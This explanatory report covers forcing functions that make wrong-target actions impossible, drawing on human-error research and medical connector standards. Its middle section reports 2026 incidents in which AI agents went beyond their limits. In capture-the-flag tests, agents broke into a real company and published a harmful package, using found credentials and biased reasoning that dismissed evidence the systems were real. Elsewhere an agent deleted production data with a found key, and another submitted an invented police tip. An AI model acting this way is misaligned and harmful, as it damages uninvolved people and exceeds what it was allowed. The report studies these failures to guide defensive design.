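# Forcing functions in agent tool interfaces: making actions on the wrong system impossible

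## Wrong-target actions and forcing functions

A forcing function is a design feature that prevents an erroneous action, whatever the operator believes or intends. For example, opening a microwave oven's door cuts the power, so nobody can reach into a running oven. The term comes from the study of human error, and engineers have applied the idea to cars, factory machines and hospital equipment. It is also relevant to AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task by calling tools in a loop and reading the results, because agents sometimes send a well-formed command to the wrong system.

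Suppose a developer asks an agent to empty the test copy of a customer database before a new round of tests. The agent can only act on the database through a tool call, a request with named arguments that other software carries out. It calls a delete tool, with one argument for the database and another for the tables. The command and tables are right, but the database argument is the address of production, the live database that customers use. The software connects to production and presents a credential, a secret or signed token that a system accepts as proof of permission. The same credential works for both databases, so the software deletes the customer records.

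The target of an action is the system, account, record or person it takes effect on. A wrong-target action is one that would have been acceptable on the intended target but takes effect on a different one. The intended target is the one meant by whoever set the task, since the agent's own plan may already be wrong.

People made this error before agents did. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes an attempt by the company, which hosts software projects, to re-synchronise a standby database with the primary. The repair required an empty data directory on the standby. An engineer ran the deletion on the primary instead, noticed within a second or two and stopped it, but about 300 GB had already been deleted. The two machines' hostnames were identical except that one began with db1 and the other with db2.

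### The right action on the wrong object

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, the psychologist Donald Norman (1981) examined roughly 1,000 recorded errors and called one group of them description errors. For example, one person puts the lid of a sugar bowl on a coffee cup with the same size opening. Another, wanting rice, pours cooking oil into the measuring cup because the rice and the oil are both in glass containers on the counter. Norman attributes these errors to a description of the object that is too vague to pick out only one thing, so the person performs the right action on the wrong object.

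Norman's later book, *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013), adds that the error is more likely when the right and wrong objects have a lot in common and when many candidates are present at once. A description can also work for years and then fail because a second, similar object appears. For example, "the customer database" identifies one database until somebody copies it. Test copies are an awkward case because the more closely they resemble production, the more useful they are.

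Norman treats mode errors separately, but they often lead to wrong-target actions as well. A mode error happens when a control does different things in different states and the operator is wrong about the current state. In an Airbus accident he recounts, the pilots entered a figure they meant as a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet per minute. The autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, where the same figure meant 3,300 feet per minute. A command line allows the same error when a typed command acts on whichever machine the session is connected to.

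### Slips, mistakes and violations

Wrong-target actions have different causes, and which remedies work depends on the cause. Norman and the British psychologist James Reason divided human error into slips and mistakes, and both men treated violations as a separate category.

A slip is an error in carrying out a correct intention. Reason's chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* gives the example of a physician who writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5. An agent would make a similar slip if it wrote a plan that named the test copy and then made a call containing the production address.

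A mistake is a correctly executed action that follows from a false belief or a bad plan. Before the emergency landing of the Boeing 767 known as the Gimli Glider, someone had calculated the weight of the fuel in pounds instead of kilograms, so every later step could be carried out correctly and still be wrong. An agent makes a mistake when it uses the production address because an outdated configuration file lists that address under "test".

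A violation is an action the operator takes despite knowing, or having good reason to think, that it is not permitted. A driver commits a violation when he runs a red light because he is late and sees no other cars. So does an agent that was told to leave production alone but empties the production tables to finish its task after finding the test copy offline.

Calling an agent's error a "slip" or a "mistake" describes what its written reasoning and calls show. It does not imply that a language model has the lapses of attention that psychologists use to explain human slips. The distinction is unclear even for people. GitLab's engineer thought the session was on the standby, which sounds like a mistake, but Norman classes some errors of this kind as slips. He concludes that closing the wrong window on his own computer was both a slip and a mistake.

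The important difference for design is how easily each kind can be noticed. A slip produces a result the operator didn't intend, so a second look will often catch it. In a mistake, every step matches the plan, and *The Design of Everyday Things* points out that checking the steps carefully can then increase confidence in the wrong goal. A reminder won't prevent a violation, because the operator already has the information.

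### Forcing functions and poka-yoke

Norman defines forcing functions as constraints under which "failure at one stage prevents the next step from happening", and he takes three kinds from safety engineering:

- An interlock makes operations happen in the proper order. A car with an automatic transmission will not leave Park until the driver presses the brake.
- A lock-in keeps an operation going and prevents someone from ending it too early. His software example is the prompt that appears when a user tries to quit without saving.
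- A lockout keeps people out of a dangerous place or prevents an event. In American public buildings a gate at ground level stops people who are fleeing a fire from running on down into the basement.

In *A Taxonomy of Forcing Functions for Addressing Human Errors in Human-machine Interaction*, Wan and Bolton (2021) choose a forcing function by comparing the actions in the correct activity with those in the erroneous one. If every erroneous action is also part of the correct activity, blocking particular actions is no use, because the correct work needs them too, and only an interlock on order or context can help. If the two activities share no actions, a lockout on the erroneous ones is enough. Wan and Bolton recommend the least restrictive design that still prevents the error, because every constraint also reduces the operator's ability to improvise when something unforeseen happens.

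If an interface distinguishes only "delete" from other commands, the right deletion and the wrong one are the same action. In the scheme's terms, B equals A, so no lockout can block one without blocking the other. Once the target is part of the action, "delete on the test copy" and "delete on production" are different actions, and a designer can block deletion on production without affecting work on the test copy.

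Shigeo Shingo, an industrial engineer at Toyota, developed a similar idea for factories, which he called poka-yoke, Japanese for mistake-proofing. Grout and Downs retell one of his early examples in *A Brief Tutorial on Mistake-proofing, Poka-Yoke, and ZQC*. Workers assembling a switch with two buttons sometimes forgot to put a spring under one of them. In the new procedure, the worker first counts two springs into a small dish, and a spring left in the dish at the end means that one is missing from the switch. Their other example comes from General Motors, where a machine welded nuts to a metal panel out of the operator's sight and sometimes ran with no nut in place. Engineers ran an insulated wire through the electrode so that current could flow only through a nut, which keeps the machine idle when the nut is missing.

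Both devices are poka-yoke, but Shingo distinguished control methods, which stop the process, from warning methods, which only draw attention to the fault. The wire is a control method, while the dish is a warning method because a worker in a hurry can still pass on a switch with one spring. Shingo would accept a warning where the fault did little harm, or where technical or economic obstacles made a control extremely difficult. Only his control methods are forcing functions as this report uses the term. A warning is a label, colour, banner or instruction that can alert the operator to an error but leaves the action possible. imaginari.es' *Errorproofing Lens*, a catalogue of design patterns, illustrates the difference with a dashboard light for an unfastened seatbelt and an ignition that will not start the car until the driver fastens the belt.

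### Labels, checklists and training

Most organisations try the weaker remedies first, and these do some good. After its accident, Airbus changed the display so that vertical speed always appeared with four digits and angle with two. This label probably helps, but a pilot can still select the wrong mode. Norman calls checklists proven tools, particularly against slips and memory lapses. He also notes that when several people check the same gauges in turn, each may relax because the others are checking too, so adding checkers can make an error more likely.

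Training and exhortation leave the operator the most freedom but depend entirely on the operator. Norman thinks it is a bad idea to demand constant conscious attention, because skilled work is fast as a result of being automatic. Experts make more slips than novices for the same reason. A chapter of *Mistake-Proofing the Design of Health Care Processes*, a guide from the US health research agency AHRQ, opens with a passage from Donald Berwick of the Institute for Healthcare Improvement. He grants that being careful helps, but says "it brings us nowhere near perfection".

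*Use of a Computerized Forcing Function Improves Performance in Ordering Restraints* compared a warning with a forcing function in a hospital emergency department, where physicians had to renew or discontinue orders for restraining patients before the orders expired. For the first six months, physicians could acknowledge a computer reminder and carry on. After that, the computer denied them access until they had dealt with the order. The paper concludes that the forcing function improved performance. Because the study compared successive periods, other changes in the department could have contributed. The lock also only ensured that physicians responded, so they could still regain access by renewing an order that should have been discontinued.

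People also resist forcing functions. Many trains have a control that the driver must hold down to keep the train running, and some drivers tied it down or put a weight on it. Norman advises keeping the nuisance small enough that people leave the safeguard alone.

### What "impossible" means in software

A plug of the wrong shape will not fit into a socket, and hospitals have tried to apply the same principle to tubes and syringes. Software has no physical shapes, and every barrier in it is more software, so "impossible" needs a definition. A wrong-target action is impossible when, under certain listed assumptions, no call the agent can form takes effect on the wrong target.

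Let C be the set of all calls the agent can form, T(c) the set of targets on which a call c takes effect, and P the set of permitted targets. The mechanism must ensure that T(c) lies inside P for every c in C. This includes calls the agent might make when it is confused, when it has picked up a hostile instruction from a web page, or when it is actively trying to get round the rule. If an agent chose the wrong database only once in a million runs, the mechanism would still not meet the definition, because the agent can form that call and the call would work.

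The claim rests on three assumptions. First, the code that checks permissions has no relevant bug, and the agent cannot forge a credential. Second, there is no other path to the target, such as a second tool, a password left in a readable file, or a general-purpose tool like a shell, from which a program can reach many systems. Third, somebody has set P correctly. If an administrator has put production on the list of permitted targets, the deletion goes through even though the mechanism works as designed. Physical barriers also rest on assumptions, as the weighted-down train controls show, but a spare password in a file is much harder to notice than a brick on a pedal.

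P can also be accurate but too wide. An agent that needs two test copies for two different jobs must have both in P, so nothing prevents it from emptying one when the developer meant the other.

There are two ways to keep T(c) inside P. The system can refuse a bad call when it arrives, or the interface can make such a call impossible to write. Teaching slides in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* use the word "gagging" for designs that keep a user from expressing an intention the system cannot carry out. An example would be a delete tool that has no database argument and connects only to the test copy.

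Three common designs show what counts as a forcing function, and the first is the confirmation box. Norman counts the "save before quitting?" prompt as a forcing function, and it does block the exit until the user answers. Against a wrong-target action, though, it is only a warning and doesn't meet the definition, because the user can answer "yes" and make the error anyway. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) describes a user who, out of habit, clicks Yes to closing an hour's work without saving. Norman argues that people asked to confirm tend to think about the action and hardly at all about its object. He expects a box to catch a slip, because the user expected something else to happen, but to do little against a mistake, because the user expected the box. An agent can also get past the box by making one more call to confirm.

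A red banner on the production system warns people without stopping them, and GitLab chose roughly this remedy after an engineer deleted data on the wrong machine. The company planned command prompts that would distinguish its machines more clearly, and its engineers had suggested red for production and yellow for staging, the environment for trying out changes. It decided against blocking commands. It argued that a safer delete command would protect against one kind of accident but not against disk corruption, so effort should go into quick recovery. This was reasonable. The repair that night also involved changing a setting on the primary database server, so shutting the engineers out of that machine would have stopped the work. A red prompt might well have saved the data, given how fast the engineer saw the error. But recovery was what failed that night. The regular backups did not exist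 because the backup program was the wrong version for the database, and the emails reporting its errors had bounced. GitLab lost about six hours of changes, affecting by its estimate 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

A test account with no rights on production is a forcing function, as long as its assumptions hold. The agent can still send a call to the production address, but production will refuse it, whether the call was a slip, a mistake or a violation. The assumption that needs the most care is that the agent has no other path to real systems. When GitLab copies production data into its staging environment, it removes the webhooks, which are automatic messages that tell outside systems about changes in the data, so that nobody triggers them by accident. If someone left them in, an agent with no production rights could make a harmless change to the test copy and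 trigger real actions at other companies.

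## How AI agents have acted on the wrong system

In 2026, AI agents attacked a real company instead of a fictional one, published a harmful package on a live software registry, reset or deleted data in two production databases, and sent an invented tip to a police force. Most of these agents ran on Claude models from the AI company Anthropic, which has published reports on three of the five cases. The two database cases are less well documented.

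The attack on the company and the harmful package both came from capture-the-flag challenges built by an outside firm, Irregular. In such a challenge, a model gets a fictional scenario and must break into a machine to retrieve a piece of secret information, called the flag. Anthropic uses capture-the-flag challenges to measure how well its models can attack computer systems, so it switches off the safeguards that would normally block the work.

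Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access and put no limits on where the models could look for the flag. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment was connected to the internet. The agents could therefore reach much of the internet, and only the people who had designed the exercise knew which targets were permitted.

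### A real company with a fictional company's name

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a made-up company's chat application. It spent about 1,800 actions on the simulated application without finding the name. It then looked for anything else belonging to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name, whose web application was open to the public. The agent broke in, downloaded the users' email addresses, read user data and deleted a user account. It stopped when the application no longer responded.

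In four separate runs of the challenge, the agent made the same error with the same business. In each run, according to Anthropic, the agent eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but did not stop for that reason.

In September Anthropic published a longer assessment, focusing most closely on the run with the most aggressive actions. In that run, the agent described the people in the database as real users in its reasoning. It still treated the business as part of the exercise because the business had the right name and was reachable from the exercise network. Reachability would have been decent evidence if the environment had been sealed, as the prompt had described it.

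Earlier errors may also have made the wrong target look more like the right one. The agent found accounts in the business's system with addresses such as "ctf@example.com" (CTF usually stands for capture-the-flag). Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left them there. Late in the run, the agent considered in its reasoning whether one of the listed users had been added for the exercise.

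Anthropic cut off the transcript at various points and questioned the model to find out what the agent took its target to be. The model answered yes 89% of the time when asked whether the business was a real operating company. It answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised to access the system, and was otherwise unsure. When asked to divide its confidence among three explanations, it assigned an average of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

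The agent's error was probably a mistake rather than a violation. It was not a slip, because the agent attacked the system it meant to attack. By its own account, everything it did followed from a false belief that it had permission. A violation includes acting with good reason to think that an action is not permitted, and the one-in-four chance of breaking into an unrelated business that the agent estimated under later questioning would be a good reason to stop. But its reasoning during the run hardly touched on permission. One more question could expose the mistake. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that it did not.

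### A live registry taken for a simulated one

Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a different fictional company. About 30 actions into the run, it found credentials inside the exercise, and these gave it access to the real internet. It soon settled on a plan to reach the flag by publishing a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry from which people install most Python software. It took the registry to be a copy inside the simulation.

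The agent spent most of the session getting an account on PyPI. It needed an email address, and at one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number so it could register the address. It published the package after about 1,400 actions. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages to examine them. One company's scanner exposed its credentials in the process, and the agent used them to get into the company's live database.

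The agent did not know this company existed when it published the package. In the database example, one argument of one call determines which system the deletion affects. But a call to publish a package names only the registry, and its effects fall on whoever installs the package. The set of affected systems, T(c), therefore depends on what strangers do after the call, and the agent could not have identified them by checking the address more carefully. When the scanners installed the package, the agent described them in its reasoning as scripted actors in the exercise.

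The agent came close to recognising early on that it was on the real internet. At action 81 it noted that the registration page's defences against bots "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action it said that publishing on the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, but then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. Anthropic lists two of the reasons for this conclusion. The agent did not recognise the certificate authorities for its connections, although they were genuine, and it took the systems' 2026 date as a sign of staging, although the date was correct.

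If the agent's account is accurate, it was mistaken about which registry it was using. The case for calling this a violation is stronger than with Opus 4.7, because the agent had said what would make the action wrong and then saw a great deal of evidence that this condition held. Anthropic changed its mind about how much weight to give the agent's stated belief.

### Anthropic's two readings

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. The models had been told they had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat whatever they found as simulated, and their task was to attack an outside system. Realistic details were little help in telling whether a target was real or simulated, because designers of such exercises add them on purpose.

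Anthropic also found a third incident somewhat reassuring. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems, which it mistook for part of the exercise, but stopped when it recognised that the company was real. This was the newest of the three models, so the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, though Anthropic cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

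By the end of August, Anthropic had added to this account in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which describes a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The September assessment calls these two issues biased reasoning and recklessness. It also covers a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a third party's machine. Anthropic says in the assessment that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based on what they said they believed.

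The main evidence for bias comes from a test in which Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the tool results from the incident, one at a time and without context. These instances judged 79% of the results likely to have come from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly labelled about 1% as signs of the real internet, described 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the rest. The model was evidently able to interpret the results correctly but did not do so during the task.

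The timing of the agent's doubts supports the same conclusion. When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked whether the agent's actions might affect real systems, the share of answers acknowledging this possibility peaked at about 88% shortly after the agent had committed to publishing the package. It fell to about 15% over the next couple of hundred actions and was near zero when the agent published the package, although the evidence that the internet was real had not weakened. In replays of the transcript, stronger evidence had little effect on the agent's actions until a line of output stated outright that the internet was real.

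The internal research model looks less reassuring on the second reading as well. After a long time testing whether its internet was real, it concluded that it was inside a complete replica. Separate instances interpreted 66% of its observations as signs of a real system, while the model itself had interpreted 31% that way. Its decision to stop may have been luck, since it seldom stopped when Anthropic replayed the end of the run.

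Anthropic also used tools that try to read a model's internal state. These suggested that Mythos 5 had doubts it had not written down, but the company considers the results inconclusive. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning, and it could not identify a single root cause. All these findings come from Anthropic's assessment of its own products. The company has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation.

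The September assessment still holds that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The two readings differ on how much a warning could do. If the agents had simply been misinformed, a correct prompt should have fixed most of the problem, and in July Anthropic thought that clearly stating which systems were in scope would likely have kept Claude off the internet. But an agent that reinterprets evidence to suit its task can also reinterpret a label or a banner. The second reading therefore gives a stronger reason to want a barrier that works regardless of what the agent concludes. The July view may still be right, though, since none of the prompts clearly stated which systems were in scope.

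### Two production databases

In the other cases, the agents were doing ordinary work and had not been told to attack anything. One developer reported that in July, Claude Opus 5 passed the address of a production database to a Prisma option meant for a disposable database, which reset 22 tables. Nobody else appears to have confirmed this, so it is best read as an example of how such an error can happen.

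Prisma is a toolkit for managing a database's structure from code. Some of its commands work out what a set of changes will do by first trying them on a scratch database, which Prisma calls a shadow database. Prisma clears this database in the process, which is harmless as long as it contains nothing of value. But the option that specifies the shadow database takes an address, and production and scratch databases have addresses in the same format. Prisma can therefore accept the address of a production database and clear that database instead.

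The outcome alone does not show what kind of error this was. If the agent meant to supply a scratch address but wrote the production one, it made a slip. If it thought the production address belonged in that option, perhaps because it took the option to mean "the database to compare against", it made a mistake about the tool. Rereading the command would probably reveal only the slip.

The case also differs from the deletion described at the start of the previous section, where the agent called a delete tool and anyone reading the call could see that something would be deleted. Here the destructive step is a side effect of the option that contains the address, and the same address in a neighbouring option might have done no harm.

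In April an agent at PocketOS, a software company, deleted production data with a key it had found. Reports disagree about the key and about which company hosted the data, but the undisputed facts show two errors. The agent used a permission nobody had given it for the job, and it used that permission on production data.

Using a found key looks like a violation, at least if the agent had reason to know that the key was meant for something else. The deletion could still have been a mistake, if the agent thought the data belonged to a test system. A person or an agent can commit both errors in a few seconds, though the remedies differ. Better information about which data is live might have prevented the deletion, but it would have left a working production key where the next agent could find it.

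### An invented tip to the police

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder through a website the Philadelphia police use to collect information from the public. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, one of which described the murder and contained a tip form.

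According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic reported that the agent's instructions barred it from buying anything, opening or signing in to accounts, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". In the tip, the agent wrote that it might have information about the case and recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description of a perpetrator.

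The police learned of the message only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never passed on to investigators. They called the delay unacceptable.

This case fits the definition of a wrong-target action less well than the others. The invented message would have been acceptable on a mock form, but it took effect on a real one. The agent had no mock form to use instead, and whoever set the task had sent it to randomly chosen live pages, so it was where it was supposed to be. In the terms of the previous section, the agent stayed within the set of permitted targets P, but that set was far too wide.

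This was most likely a mistake, in which the agent treated a live form as material for an example. The people who wrote the instructions were partly responsible. They had listed particular dangerous actions but left out the general one of sending something false to a person who will take it seriously. A rule against "anything destructive" might have covered the tip, but an agent could easily read that as being only about deleting things.

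Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the October report, has a separate category for sensitive forms that Claude submitted on real websites. The other three categories are running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits in a tool for fetching pages. Those look more like violations, since in each the agent got around some kind of limit. Anthropic describes most of the behaviours as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The police tip does not obviously fit that description, because no restriction stood between the agent and the form. Fortune reports another form incident that comes closer, in which an Anthropic model submitted forms on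 a government website although it was supposed to stop before submitting them.

### How often it happens

Nobody has published a general rate of wrong-target actions by AI agents. Existing figures measure other things or include only the worst cases.

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, the model broke into a real organisation's systems. Those six runs made up three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review, and Claude found the same four incidents, across seven runs, and nothing else as severe.

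These numbers are a poor guide to how often an agent errs when it has the chance. Most of the 481 million transcripts were not from tests with a misconfigured network, and an agent cannot attack a real company that it cannot reach. The search also covered only incidents above a certain severity. The company's October report, a month later, described further actions on real websites that it considered significantly less serious. Some actions on the wrong system also go unnoticed. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had contacted by July had detected the intrusion.

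Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a much higher rate from a capture-the-flag test of Mythos 5 run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In nine of 43 runs, or about 21%, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards were off. "Unsanctioned" covers anything beyond the intended scope of the test, so some of those actions may have hit the system the agent meant to hit. The figure is mainly useful as a reminder that the rate of unsanctioned actions can be high when a persistent agent works on a hard task with open network access.

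Outside the laboratories, the only evidence is collections of incidents. Cyera, a company that sells data security, has counted 188 cases. Such a count depends on which incidents people report and which ones the compiler includes, and a security vendor has an interest in a large number. Even a perfect count would not give a rate without the number of tasks that agents completed in the same period. Cyera's count can show little more than that the problem occurs in more than a handful of places.

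### What led the agents to the wrong target

Sorting the cases into slips, mistakes and violations shows which ones a reminder might have caught. To find where they could intervene, interface designers can sort the cases by cause. Several causes recur, and most incidents involve more than one.

**Look-alike names.** Nobody had reserved the fictional company's name for fiction, so a real company could have it too. The mistake fits Norman's account of description errors, since "anything that belongs to this company" described one target while the network was closed and two once it was open. Four runs of one model on one prompt all confused the same two companies, which four engineers probably would not do. A second copy of the same model may therefore be a poor check on the first.

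The Prisma option accepts any database address, and a good imitation of a package registry accepts the same commands as the real one. In both cases, a call meant for the harmless system is also valid on the harmful one, so the software does not reject it when it reaches the wrong system.

Over-broad keys have let agents act on the wrong systems. At PocketOS, the agent found a key that could delete production data. Mythos 5 got onto the internet with credentials it found inside the exercise, and into the security company's database with credentials the company's scanner had exposed. The early version of Opus 4.6 found a password in a file and used it to become an administrator of a stranger's machine. Each time, the system accepted the credential regardless of what it had been created for.

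**Agents have widened their search when the right target failed.** Opus 4.7 turned to the real company only after some 1,800 fruitless actions on the simulated one. The internal research model looked elsewhere when its assigned machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to abort, but the command failed because of a fault in the test software. It tried to abort seven more times during the run, and meanwhile moved on to a machine that belonged to somebody else. A limit on targets may therefore be of little use if it holds only while the intended target is available. An agent also needs a working way to abort the task.

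The most frequent confusion in Anthropic's incidents was mistaking a live system for a practice one. The prompts encouraged this by falsely stating that there was no internet access, which implied that any system the agent reached was part of the exercise. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may also lean towards assuming a system is simulated when they are uncertain. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive on a mock website or application and justified it by saying that nothing there was real. Some of these tasks had no working solution because of faults in the environment, and the model tried things like inventing data or resetting other accounts' passwords. The model was right that the sites were mock-ups, so nobody was harmed, but an agent that reasons this way could do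 harm whenever it mistakes a real site for a mock-up.

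## What medicine learned from incompatible connectors

A medical misconnection happens when someone attaches a tube or syringe to a line that leads to the wrong part of the body. It is a wrong-target action, because the drug would have been acceptable in the line the prescriber intended. For more than twenty years, hospitals and manufacturers have tried to prevent misconnections by giving different lines incompatible fittings. They have had time to learn the drawbacks of this barrier and how it fails, though their experience may not carry over to software.

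### One fitting for every tube

Many of the syringes, needles and tubes in a hospital are joined by a Luer connector, a slightly tapered cone that pushes into a matching socket. In the simpler version, the Luer slip, only friction holds the cone in place, so a tug can pull it out. The Luer lock adds a threaded collar that screws the two halves together, according to *Managing Luer Connections* from APSF, an American foundation for anaesthesia safety.

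*Small-bore Connectors*, a 2012 article in the journal Anesthesiology, traces the Luer connector to a glass syringe for which Hermann Lüer filed a patent in 1897. Fairleigh Dickinson filed a patent for the lock in 1925. The fitting was cheap, quick to use and secure, and manufacturers came to use it on lines into veins, the spine, the stomach and the airway. A single heart patient may have as many as 40 such connectors.

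A shared fitting also has safety benefits. At the 1988 Ramstein air show disaster in Germany, German syringes did not fit American connectors. According to *Small-bore Connectors*, this hindered the rescue and contributed to injuries and deaths. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) then standardised intravenous tubing so that equipment from different countries would fit together. But with a universal fitting, a syringe meant for a vein also fits lines that lead elsewhere.

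The harm from a misconnection depends on which substance enters which part of the body. *Nasogastric/nasoenteric tube-related adverse events*, a review of accidents with feeding tubes, describes a patient who died after a nurse connected a feeding set to a line into a central vein. Another patient needed surgery for a perforated stomach after someone connected the feeding tube to an oxygen supply. *Addressing human factors* describes a woman who had just given birth and died after someone connected an epidural infusion of bupivacaine, a local anaesthetic, to her intravenous line.

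The search for new connectors began largely because of errors with vincristine, a chemotherapy drug that should be injected into a vein and is usually fatal in the spinal fluid. Some patients on vincristine also receive other chemotherapy drugs by spinal injection, and a Luer syringe of vincristine fits the spinal needle. *Small-bore Connectors* cites a World Health Organization count of 58 vincristine injections into the spinal fluid between 1968 and 2007. *Reducing Risk of Epidural-Intravenous Misconnections* (Block, Horn and Schlesinger, 2012) reports 13 in the United Kingdom since 1985. Ten of those patients died and the other three were permanently paralysed.

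Patients can also misconnect lines. *Inadvertent Epidural and Intravenous Line Swap* (Dias, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) describes a man recovering from knee surgery who unplugged his own lines to use the toilet at night, then reconnected them the wrong way round. For up to six hours, a pump meant for his epidural sent local anaesthetic into his vein. He came to no harm. Connectors of different shapes would have prevented the swap, which no amount of training for nurses could have done.

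### 130 reported misconnections

The fullest collection of cases covers misconnections involving the spine and nerves. In *Neuraxial and peripheral misconnection events leading to wrong-route medication errors*, Viscusi, Hugo and colleagues searched medical databases and public documents from 1999 to 2019. They included only confirmed misconnections where the report gave the drug and the patient's outcome, and excluded errors with other causes, such as a mislabelled bag. They found 133 cases and could establish the exact route in 130.

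Three destinations account for nearly all of them: a vein, the epidural space and the spinal fluid. The epidural space lies just outside the membrane around the spinal fluid, and anaesthetists often place a thin tube there for pain relief. An injection into the spinal fluid is called intrathecal. "Neuraxial" covers both the epidural and intrathecal routes. A nerve block is an injection of anaesthetic around a nerve elsewhere in the body.

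| Where the drug should have gone | Where it went | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidural space | Vein | 38 | 29.2% |
| Vein | Epidural space | 36 | 27.7% |
| Vein | Spinal fluid | 33 | 25.4% |
| Around a nerve (nerve block) | Vein | 17 | 13.1% |
| Other combinations | | 6 | 4.6% |

The errors happen in both directions. In 69 cases, a drug meant for a vein went into the epidural space or the spinal fluid, and in 55, a drug meant for the epidural space or a nerve went into a vein. A connector that blocks only one direction would still allow many of these errors.

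The outcome depended most on the drug. Of the 26 deaths in the review, 16 followed chemotherapy drugs, and 15 of those were from vincristine. Muscle relaxants and local anaesthetics accounted for four deaths each. In other cases, patients survived but had seizures, spinal cord injuries or paralysis.

These figures can't be converted into rates because nobody knows how many injections took place over the same period, and doctors are probably more likely to publish a death than a misconnection that did no harm. Viscusi and colleagues note that studies using observers or anonymous reporting found more errors than studies of voluntary reports. Data from two national reporting systems suggest that misconnections cause between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25 of the drug errors that involve intravenous lines. Becton Dickinson, which makes connectors, paid for the review and employs two of its four authors.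 This is a reason to be cautious about the paper's recommendations, but less so about its case counts, which rest on published reports.

### A different shape for each use

Hospitals first tried to change what people did. Block and colleagues list new policies, retraining, second signatures, moved equipment and clearer labels, and say that patient-safety experts rate all of these as weak. In 2010 Australia adopted national recommendations for labelling each line with the part of the body it leads to. Such a label can help a tired nurse, but it doesn't physically prevent anyone from connecting the wrong syringe.

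A pharmacy can also supply vincristine in a small infusion bag instead of a syringe, so that the drug no longer looks like a spinal injection and a doctor cannot simply inject it by hand. But the bag's tubing may still end in a Luer fitting, which a confused or determined person could connect to a spinal needle.

Changing the connector took several attempts. In 1996 a voluntary American standard recommended that feeding equipment not fit Luer locks. MDDI (2009), a trade magazine for device makers, notes that nobody developed an alternative design to go with it and that not all manufacturers followed it. In 2000 the European standards committee recommended reserving Luer fittings for lines into blood vessels. Manufacturers and clinicians objected, citing cost and doctors' preferences. Work on a shared international standard began only after a meeting in Paris in 2006.

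The result was ISO 80369, whose first part came out in 2010. It divides small connectors by use: breathing systems, feeding, urinary tubing, inflatable limb cuffs, neuraxial lines, and lines into blood vessels. It keeps the Luer fitting only for hypodermic syringes and lines into blood vessels. Every other use is supposed to get a connector that fits neither Luer nor any of the others.

That requirement applies to pairs of connectors, so a designer cannot check it by examining only one. *The "Luer" of a Simple Device* (Feldman, 2021) quotes the standard's aim of assessing "non-interconnectable characteristics" from the connectors' "inherent design and dimensions". In practice, designers compare each connector's dimensions with the others' and then try to force together the pairs that should not connect.

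The Luer fitting also had to become more precise. Under the previous standard, according to Medical Design Briefs (2024), manufacturers had to check a connector with a gauge and show that it performed properly, but they could often explain away a failure on the gauge. The part of the new standard that covers connectors for blood vessels requires full compliance on materials, dimensions and performance. Materials probably matter because a soft plastic cone can deform enough to enter a socket of the wrong size. If one manufacturer's Luer fittings are slightly too large or too flexible, they can fit other manufacturers' connectors that were designed to be incompatible with them.

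Feeding tubes were the first to change. The new connector is called ENFit, and Logan and Hancock (2014) announced in *Improving Patient Safety* that manufacturers would begin launching the new feeding devices that year. In *New Non-Luer Connectors*, Jaffe describes a test of a feeding connector with 40 people from intensive care units, half of them from newborn units, and 24 people representing home care. The test was meant to show whether they would try to attach the connector to other ports on a manikin. This is a stricter test than whether the connector fits, because a carer who tries and fails loses time and may reach for an adapter.

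NRFit is the connector for the spine and nerve blocks. ISO published its specification in 2016 as part 6 of the standard. The connector is narrower and longer than a Luer fitting, and NursingCenter (2020) explains that it fits neither Luer nor ENFit. An anaesthetist cannot attach a Luer syringe of an intravenous drug to an NRFit spinal needle, whatever they believe is in the syringe.

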